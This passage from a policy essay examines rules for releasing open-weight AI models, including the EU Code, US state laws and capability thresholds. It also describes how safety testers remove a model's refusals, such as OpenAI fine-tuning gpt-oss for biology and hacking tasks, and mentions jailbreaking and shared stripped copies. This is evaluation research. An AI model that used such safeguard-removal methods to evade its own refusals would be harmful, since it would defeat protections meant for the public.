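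A signatory could also argue that the risk is acceptable anyway. Signatories estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, and they can consider how many people would want to misuse the model and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A bad result with the safeguards removed is strong evidence against publishing, but it does not automatically prohibit release under the Code. Two careful companies could reach different decisions from the same score. That may reassure critics of a fixed testing standard, but people who want a firm limit will probably see it as a loophole.

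The Code's drafters consider changing a model's license another way to restrict it. This is weak protection for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the license prohibited it. A license may still influence companies with something to lose in court, but a terrorist will ignore it.

Comparison with other models matters less than in DeepSeek's policy. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no new danger. The developer can then skip outside evaluations and some publication and monitoring duties. But it must know the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards well, so the reference is usually a model it built itself. The downloadable weights of someone else's open model don't provide enough information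 on their own.

The Code uses a much looser comparison for protection against theft. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one. The Code doesn't apply this reasoning to publication. A signatory can't justify releasing weights merely by pointing to an equally dangerous model that is already online, although that model may lower the signatory's estimate of the added harm.

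### What the Commission can do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before the rules took effect comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan's article for The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

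The AI Office can test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for doing so. The Office can check whether a developer complies when the available information is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses can be fined. The article neither requires nor forbids removing a model's safeguards before testing. If the model is open-weight, the Office could download a copy and try this without the developer's permission.

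The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the strongest powers. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request new measures against a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the wording does not attach this condition to withdrawal. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

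These powers fall short of a licensing system, because a company doesn't need permission before it publishes a model. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety report by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, if it first supplies a shorter version with its reasons for proceeding. The Office could therefore receive the complete test results three weeks after the weights went online, and a recall at that point wouldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

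The preamble to the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, urges developers to contact the AI Office early, especially about planned open-source releases, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. Article 92 does not restrict testing to models already on the market, so the Commission could act before publication if it learned enough in time. But there is usually the least evidence about a model at that stage.

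The burden falls mostly on the original developer, which has to anticipate before publishing a model that others may strip out its refusals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who fine-tunes a model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases. Stripping the refusals from a downloaded model takes little computing, so the person who does it will often fall outside these rules, though other laws may apply.

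The AI Office has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before enforcement began, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office has the legal power to withdraw a model, but it will need good evidence to use that power against a company that contests the result, and careful tests of this kind take skilled staff several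 weeks.

### American federal policy

President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting rules for developers of advanced models and told the U.S. Commerce Department to study those with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the department advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

The report proposed a demanding test for changing course. The NTIA, the agency that wrote it, counted a danger as marginal risk only if it met three conditions. Open weights must make the danger worse than closed models do. The danger must exceed that from other technology, such as search engines, and from lesser AI models. Future open models must add to the danger from those already released. A model could do very badly in a safeguards-removed assessment and still not meet the last condition if a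 comparable model were already online.

The agency acknowledged a flaw in this approach. Researchers mostly study already-released models, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might come too late to restrict it. This is a good argument for testing before release. The agency didn't settle what the government should do about a bad result, and in January 2025 President Trump rescinded the order that commissioned the work.

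The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body, gave more practical advice in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), issued as drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. Both drafts advise developers to estimate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release, and release it only when they have managed the risk adequately. They note that a developer has few options left after publishing weights, and advise companies to consider whether misusers could get around their safeguards. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk and gives more attention to the circumstances of open developers. The guideline remained a draft through 2025, and even a final version would be voluntary, though it could become more important if a law or a court treated it as the measure of reasonable care.

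*Beyond the Binary* found that, as of July 2025, the United States had no enforceable framework specific to open-weight models, and there was little comparable elsewhere. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services covered both open and closed models but focused on matters such as content control and users' rights. Britain had a government institute that tested advanced models but no specific rules for open ones.

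The Trump administration moved toward testing in 2026, with an executive order in June and a voluntary framework for reviewing new frontier models in August. Open-weight models made by American companies are reportedly exempt, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviewers remove a model's safeguards before testing it.

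The exemption makes sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but little sense as a safety measure, because it leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most. A voluntary scheme that exempts American open weights can't amount to a ban on them.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. Making weights available for others to copy and modify counts as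 a release.

SB 53 does not require developers to remove a model's safeguards before testing, and it gives no official the power to block publication. But it does require a large developer to comply with its own framework, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. If a company's framework rules out publishing the weights of a model that crosses a certain threshold with its safeguards removed, publishing them anyway could break the law. The company can revise its framework but must publish the change and its reasons. SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary release condition enforceable for as long as the company keeps it, which may discourage companies from writing strict conditions.

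SB 53 also uses a narrower version of marginal risk than the federal report does. The law excludes harm from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can claim the exclusion by citing a textbook but not a rival's open model.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed the bill removed that prohibition. The resulting law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

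Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, unlike the other two states' laws, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this requirement as a first among state laws. An audit might reveal that a company hadn't tested its open models as thoroughly as it claimed. Like New York's law, SB 315 relies on scrutiny and penalties rather than official approval of each release.

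A developer could face fines or embarrassment under any of the three laws, but it can still publish a dangerous model if it makes the required disclosures and keeps its own promises. The main duties don't apply to a small open-weight laboratory with modest revenue, however capable its model is.

### The Senate draft

Congress has considered a stronger power. In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms that Reuters had learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

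The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill is the only American measure that would clearly let an official prevent a model's publication. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

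The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Most open-weight models might therefore not be covered at first, but might be as they improve, unless the threshold rises with the frontier. The terms Reuters reported did not include an exemption for open weights like the one in the August framework.

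The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. For open weights, the test method matters at least as much as who runs the tests. A model that passed with its trained refusals in place might fail once officials removed them. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the government had overestimated what misusers could do with the model.

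## When does a rule based on capability amount to a ban?

A rule that lets developers publish weights only after a good test result could stop every strong open model, a few of them or none. Critics tend to say it would stop them all and defenders that it would stop none, and both often leave out steps in their arguments. Some of those steps are logical inferences, while others are claims about models, which may be true one year and false the next.

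### The ban argument in six steps

Dean Ball, who analyzes state policy, made an early version of the argument in February 2024, when he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the first draft of SB 1047 would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". That July, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained how this might happen. The bill covered fine-tuned copies, and Meta couldn't stop other people from training the refusals out of its Llama models, so Meta might have to keep the weights private to comply.

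Applied to safeguards-removed assessments in general, the full argument runs:

1. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its model-level safeguards. (Empirical.)
2. Testers should therefore give those safeguards no credit. (A judgment about which misusers matter.)
3. Service-level safeguards don't come with the download, so only the model's raw capability counts. (Logical, if step 2 holds.)
4. Capable models cross the threshold. (Empirical, and it depends on what "capable" means.)
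5. Nothing the developer can do will lower the result. (Empirical.)
6. Under a release condition, no developer may publish a capable model. (Logical.)

Anyone who accepts steps 1 to 5 has to accept step 6, so a defender must reject at least one of them.

Step 1 is true now, as the *Financial Times* test of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 showed. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there built TamperBench, a tool that simulates many attacks on safeguards in a standard way, and found significant weaknesses in leading open models. Somebody may one day invent refusals that survive tampering, but a regulator can't rely on that yet.

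Step 2 does not follow from step 1. A safeguard that an expert can remove in minutes may still stop a person who never tries to remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of four release policies. In the model, if a developer publishes weights with default safeguards, sophisticated adversaries get as much help as they would from an unrestricted model, but casual misuse falls by a fraction δ. Testers who give the safeguards no credit are treating δ as zero.

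*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, for Concordia AI and Z.ai) gives a good reason for doing so, which is that ordinary users don't need to strip a model themselves when a more skilled team can do it once and share the result. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some casual misusers away, but it would do that even if the models had no safeguards. For catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, the main worry is a few competent people, so δ hardly matters. It would matter more in a rule about scams or faked images.

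Step 3 leaves out several things that affect how dangerous a release is. 刘 notes that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do it. A capability score alone therefore can't determine the risk of losing control of a model. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society can defend itself. For example, the same biological skill in a model does less harm if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

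Step 3 also leaves out the benefits of release. Understanding AI argued, much as Ng did about electric motors, that requiring truck makers to certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb would in effect ban trucks. A model that helps attackers break into computer systems may help defenders even more, but according to the article, it was unclear whether SB 1047 would have let Meta argue this in court.

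These objections are mostly about where to put the threshold. A regulator can raise it to allow for good defenses or large benefits. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can make some of these arguments for an individual model, but a developer facing a fixed limit can't, so whoever sets the limit has to consider them all beforehand. A rule about measured capability is also easier to comply with than the one in the truck comparison, because a developer can measure what its model can do but can't promise how strangers will use it.

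Most of the disagreement is about step 4, because "capable" has two meanings. Critics use it to mean useful, as in good at writing code or analyzing documents, while the test measures narrower skills, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network. DeepSeek grades each new model separately in its four risk areas because a model with modest overall scores could still be the most dangerous in one of them, according to ChinaTechNews. A very useful model could also be little help in making a pathogen. OpenAI's gpt-oss was a strong model for its time, but it stayed below the company's "High" level for biological risk even after malicious fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

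Defenders of capability-based rules reply that the rules don't apply to a model below the threshold, however useful it is. Mowshowitz answered Ball this way in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, arguing that the bill would have covered no open model that existed then and only a minority of future ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but wants a ban on any that fail a safety assessment, because mandatory reviews would otherwise have no force.

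Critics can respond that a condition nobody meets is a ban, whatever the law calls it. A town that admitted only cars weighing less than 100 kilograms would have banned cars. Mowshowitz, quoted in Understanding AI, answered that if the bill stopped some models, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". But this defends a ban on those models rather than denying that there is one. It also holds only if the threshold marks a real danger. Understanding AI accepted the reasoning for risks to human survival but found it dubious for ordinary risks.

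Step 5 depends on how developers train their models. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defenses, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. If such methods work well enough, a developer can lower the test result, and the argument fails at step 5 even for models that are very capable in other ways.

### The release condition and a worked example

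A short formula makes steps 4 to 6 easier to check. Let C be a model's stripped capability, its score on a test of dangerous skill after testers have removed its safeguards. Let T be the capability threshold and m a safety margin. The developer may publish the weights only if

C < T − m.

The first draft of SB 1047, which Ball quotes, stated much the same condition in words. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes people might make after training. The developer was to make this judgment before training began, so C would have been a forecast.

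Mowshowitz pointed out that the condition was an escape clause. A developer that couldn't meet it could still train the model under strict security and demonstrate its safety afterwards. That was a real option for closed models, but the developer of an open model would have had to prevent people from using modified copies to cause critical harm, which no developer can do after releasing the weights. Meeting the condition was therefore the only practical way to release a model with open weights.

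DeepSeek's rule for its most capable models has the same form, since it requires a documented safety margin below the company's red lines. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, ChinaTechNews reports, and hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large m is.

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed limit affects open models over time. Suppose the best open models score C = 88 on an index of dangerous capability, the limit T is 100, and the best score rises by 2 points a month. The rule would block the best open model after (T − m − C) / 2 months, where m is a margin subtracted from the limit. With no margin, that is (100 − 0 − 88) / 2, or six months. With a margin of 6, it is (100 − 6 − 88) / 2, or three months.

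| Months from now | Best open model's score | No margin (limit of 100) | Margin of 6 (limit of 94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | May publish | May publish |
| 3 | 94 | May publish | May not publish |
| 6 | 100 | May not publish | May not publish |
| 12 | 112 | May not publish | May not publish |

When this rule takes effect, every existing open model passes. Half a year later, it blocks every leading open model, even though its text hasn't changed. If scores rose by 4 points a month, both waiting times would halve. Real progress is less regular, and dangerous capabilities may grow more slowly than general ones, especially if developers filter their training data. The result would also differ if the limit rose as other models improved.

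Once open models reach the fixed limit, people can still use the ones they have, and developers can still publish new ones that score below 94. But closed models keep improving, so the gap between open and closed models keeps widening. Understanding AI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could split the market this way, into a strong proprietary tier and a much weaker open one.

In July 2026, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) predicted something close to the invented example. Lambert thought the US government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the general ability of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Given the usual gap between closed and open models, he expected an open model to reach that level within six months. His policy forecast hasn't come true so far. MacCarthy reports that the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight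 models, including the Chinese ones Lambert mainly had in mind. But his reasoning applies to any fixed limit set just above the best open model of the day.

The size of the margin matters as much as the threshold. In the example, a margin of 6 halves the time before the rule starts to block leading models. One sound reason for a margin is that testers may do less well than a determined attacker, which would make the true C higher than the measured one. Tse and colleagues add that risk estimates for open-weight models are more uncertain than those for models behind a controlled service.

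They also argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower score than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody supervises its use. That makes sense if testers score the model as released, with its refusals working. If testers have removed the refusals and trained the model for the harmful task, C already includes part of this adjustment, and a regulator that lowered the threshold for the same reason would count the same danger twice. Any reduction beyond that adjustment would need its own justification, such as the larger number of people who might try to misuse an open model.

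The burden of proof works much like a margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the test can be wrong by 4 points either way, T is 100 and there is no separate margin. If officials have to show that a model is dangerous before they stop it, they can act only once it scores 104, which takes eight months. If the developer has to show that it is safe, the rule stops it at 96, after four months. *Beyond the Binary* favors the stricter version, under which developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively. The words "reasonably exclude", which Ball quotes from SB 1047, reflect the same choice.

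### A ban by logic

People who call such a rule a ban may mean that no capable model can pass, that the cost or legal risk deters developers whose models would pass, or that closed models of equal ability get better treatment. Each claim depends on different facts, and a different change to the rule would address it.

The claim that no capable model can pass is the easiest to state exactly. Let K be the lowest score at which someone would call a model capable. The rule bans every capable open model exactly when T − m ≤ K. If T − m is higher than K, developers can still publish capable models that score between K and T − m.

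In the version of the example with a limit of 94, models scoring from 80 to just under 94 can still be released, so someone who calls a model capable from 80 upwards wouldn't consider the rule a ban. Someone who thinks only models scoring 95 or more can compete with the best closed ones could agree on every fact and still call the rule a complete ban.

Many critics define "capable" by comparison with the frontier, so K rises as the frontier advances. Suppose "capable" means scoring within 10 points of the best closed model, which scores 96 today and also gains 2 points a month. K starts at 86 and reaches 94 after four months. From then on, no developer may publish a model that is capable in this sense unless the limit is raised, or open models keep up with closed ones in general ability while staying well behind in dangerous skill.

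A rule therefore amounts to a ban in this sense only if its release condition is binding, its limit is at or below K, and developers can't lower C. Some people may still think such a ban is justified, as Mowshowitz did. Finding out whether real open models have come close to such limits takes measurement, and general benchmark scores aren't enough, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at virology.

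Some proposals allow options between full release and no release. Tse and colleagues would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could release a green model in full, and would keep a red one private while they reassess it. The proposal for a yellow model is staged release, access for approved researchers, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and later to the public as a download. In the invented example, scores from 94 to 100 could be the yellow zone, and the leading open model would spend three months there before reaching the red zone.

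Staged release only delayed open release for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai did publish the weights. If a model is permanently limited to approved users, its weights aren't open in the ordinary sense, even though many people may benefit from it. Özcan and colleagues expect that the weights of some future models might be accessible only to verified users for approved purposes. Critics could fairly call that a ban on open release, but not on access.

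### A ban by cost or uncertainty

Whatever the threshold, a developer may also hold back a model that would have passed, because the process is too expensive or the developer fears making a legal mistake.

Ng told an audience at Y Combinator in July 2024 that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply with SB 1047. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he objected that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of the harms their models might cause, when leading researchers weren't sure what those harms were. Understanding AI expected company lawyers to be cautious, because a good lawyer will advise a client to avoid the risk when a law has several possible readings and some of them involve millions of dollars in liability. For Meta, that would have meant not publishing models above the computing threshold.

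Legal uncertainty can stop a developer from publishing a model even if the model is safely below the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing is worth $20 million to the developer, testing costs $2 million, and the developer's lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will later reject its assessment and impose $500 million in penalties and damages. The expected legal loss is $25 million, which brings the total cost to $27 million, so the developer keeps the weights private. If a clearer rule cut the legal risk to 1%, the total would fall to $7 million and the developer would publish. A higher threshold would make no difference, because the model was already below the existing one.

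Delay can have the same effect. Fortune reported that Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" if the United States created an AI regulator. In the first invented example, a model that waited four months for approval would come out 8 points behind the newest open models if those models had not had to wait. A queue matters less if everyone has to join it, or if the developer can run the tests while finishing the model.

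A rule would amount to this kind of ban only if the expected costs exceeded what the developer gains from publishing. That is more likely for open weights than for a paid service, because a developer that gives its model away has less direct revenue to offset the costs. Exemptions for small developers, a published test method and a firm deadline for officials would all weaken the complaint that the rule amounts to a ban. An exemption based on company size has a drawback, though, because a small laboratory can also publish a dangerous model.

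A well-written law can still leave uncertainty. Tse and colleagues think even careful reviewers may overestimate how durable a model's safeguards are, because the methods for evaluating them can mislead. A regulator can remove legal doubt by setting a numerical threshold and a test procedure, but the test may still miss something that attackers find later. If the developer remains liable for what it missed, the rule will deter some releases that would pass the test. Otherwise, some dangerous releases will go unpunished.

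### A ban by unequal treatment

Some critics would accept a strict limit if it applied equally to everyone. They object to a rule that would let one company sell access to a closed model but stop another from releasing the weights of an equally capable one.

A rule can amount to a ban on open weights without mentioning them. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) lists several ways for a government to block or deter unsafe models. Under one of them, an agency could act if an assessment found that a developer's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their active safeguards counted. Anthropic also suggests holding all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. But filters and account bans count as active safeguards for a closed model, so a closed model could pass while an open model with the same capability without safeguards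 fails.

The framework would exempt many open-weight developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. A small laboratory would be exempt from all of its rules, including the inequality.

Defenders say the unequal result reflects a real difference, because service-level safeguards keep working on a closed model. In the invented example, an open and a closed model both score 104 with their safeguards removed, and the limit is 94. If testing shows that the closed model's filters and monitoring reduce its risk by the equivalent of 15 points, it counts as 89 and its developer may offer it to the public. The open model still counts as 104, so its developer may not publish it. The effect of real safeguards is harder to express in points, but a regulator has to make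 some estimate of this kind.

If testers found the closed model's filters easy to get around and estimated that they were worth only 5 points, the model would count as 99 and fail too. Lambert thinks people have exaggerated the security of hosted models. He notes that outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos during its most restricted private trial and that users continue to jailbreak hosted models. The Waterloo researcher Rambhatla likewise said that the weaknesses her team found may not be unique to open models.

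MacCarthy uses the same weakness to argue for stricter rules. He says people can remove safety features from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, so this is no reason to exempt open models from review. Although Lambert fears restrictions on open models and MacCarthy wants to extend them, both would be right to reject a rule that assumed, without testing, that closed models' safeguards worked.

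A release rule also misses some dangers of closed models. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI was running its models in an internal test with their refusals of hacking requests deliberately reduced, and it took around ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI hadn't released anything, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied. This supports adding rules for models in internal use, but not dropping the rule for open weights.

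Some open developers think the comparison is wrong because publishing weights and running a service are different acts. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, blamed many of SB 1047's problems on its failure to define "release" and "deploy". The essay uses "release" for making the weights and code available, which gives no one a working product until someone deploys it. This fits Ng's view in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that safety is a property of applications. A government could then regulate whoever runs the system, though Mowshowitz's reply to Ng, that terrorists would ignore the rules, applies here too.

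Unequal treatment also affects people who only want to use the model. Commey's calculations suggest that withholding weights can delay defenders more than attackers. With values he chose for illustration rather than measured, a sophisticated adversary without the weights finds an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and an ordinary defender after about 1.43 years. This implies that 61% of these adversaries would have a substitute within a year, compared with 50% of defenders. Commey warns that casual misuse and irreversible losses could still make withholding the better policy, and each of the four policies he considers comes out best under some assumptions.

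For this complaint to succeed, the critic has to show both that an open model failed where an equally capable closed one passed, and that the difference in risk is smaller than the difference in treatment. That could be because closed models' safeguards work badly, or because officials set a lower limit for open models. Lambert expects the limit to rise more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because the developers of closed models lobby better. If officials raised the limit for closed models each time frontier models became more capable, but not for open ones, open developers would have good reason to object, unless closed models' safeguards had improved by as much.

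## How is a model tested with its safeguards removed, and how far can the result be trusted?

Testers have to estimate C, a model's capability with its safeguards removed, by acting out an attack on the model, although the release condition C < T − m treats it as a known number. Their estimate depends on which attacker they imitate, how hard they try and which skills they measure.

### The steps of a test

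Testers first choose which kind of attacker to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four. Ordinary users never change the weights and rely on tricks and tools published by others. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams can retrain a model thoroughly and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. The choice sets the test's budget, including how much computing time the testers may use and whether they may hire specialists.

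The testers then remove the model's refusals, which can hide its skill. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, had this problem when comparing Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A low score for Opus 4.7 would not have been evidence that it lacked hacking skill. After removing refusals, careful testers count those that remain and check that the model still answers ordinary questions well, since clumsy removal can damage it.

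After any further training in the dangerous subject, thorough testers give the model tools that a real attacker would have, such as a web browser, and test it on biology and cybersecurity tasks. They compare its scores with the capability threshold and with other models' scores, to help judge how much a release would add to what other models can already do.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the first detailed example of testing a model with its safeguards removed in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. Before then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

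OpenAI wanted to know how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it advanced the frontier in biology or cybersecurity. It also wanted to know how much a determined effort could raise the model's scores, and how easily someone could make that effort after the release. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model as good from scratch.

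OpenAI made three modified versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. It trained the first to stop refusing requests, and that version then refused almost no unsafe ones and kept its scores on general science questions. The second also had further training in biology and in using a web browser. OpenAI trained the third on 264 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because it thought extra training was unlikely to bring the model near the threshold.

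The biology version did best on written questions and worst on practical troubleshooting:

| Biology test | Task | Expert baseline | Result for the biology version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; the released model scored 0% because it refused |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | Below the baseline, but one point above OpenAI's closed model o3 |
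| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the baseline and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished procedures that experts have used themselves | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3, but clearly above other open models |

The comparison with o3 was important because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four tests and one point above it on the other. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned model matched o3 on average and scored three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

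OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one rival scored about as well as gpt-oss did before fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This underestimate made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little.

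Extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so training away its refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

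An attacker can also simply try again, so OpenAI estimated how far persistence would raise the score. It used the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, each attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way. Suppose p is 10% and the attacker tries ten times. The chance of success is 65% if α is 1 but only 28% if α is 0.5.

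OpenAI estimated from its real data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. It thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but might be deterred on a live system, where the attacker wants to stay unseen. Cheaper models have since made repeated attempts more affordable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, put the average cost of a solved task at 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both solved every time. At those prices, 367 attempts would cost about $100 with the open model and about $4,600 with the closed one.

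OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach High capability, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It also warned that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach that level. Developers would then need new ways to keep releases safe, such as methods that stop people from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defenses against biological and cyber threats.

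### What outside reviewers made of it

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table shows eight, apparently because METR considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed. OpenAI had asked for changes it could make within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

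METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology evaluations on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The judgment that o3 was below High, and so the judgment about gpt-oss, therefore depended heavily on whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts.

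OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to say clearly what counts as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. The choice of baseline alone can change whether a model is judged to be below a threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the 80% scored by combining the experts' most common answers. An outsider can't check a claim that a model is below a threshold without knowing which figure the developer used.

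METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI later presented the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release, and they wrote that the field had no standard procedure. Government testers have examined newer models, but less aggressively. UK AISI measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro after their release, without any special effort to bring out their best performance. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

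### How the gap grows with size

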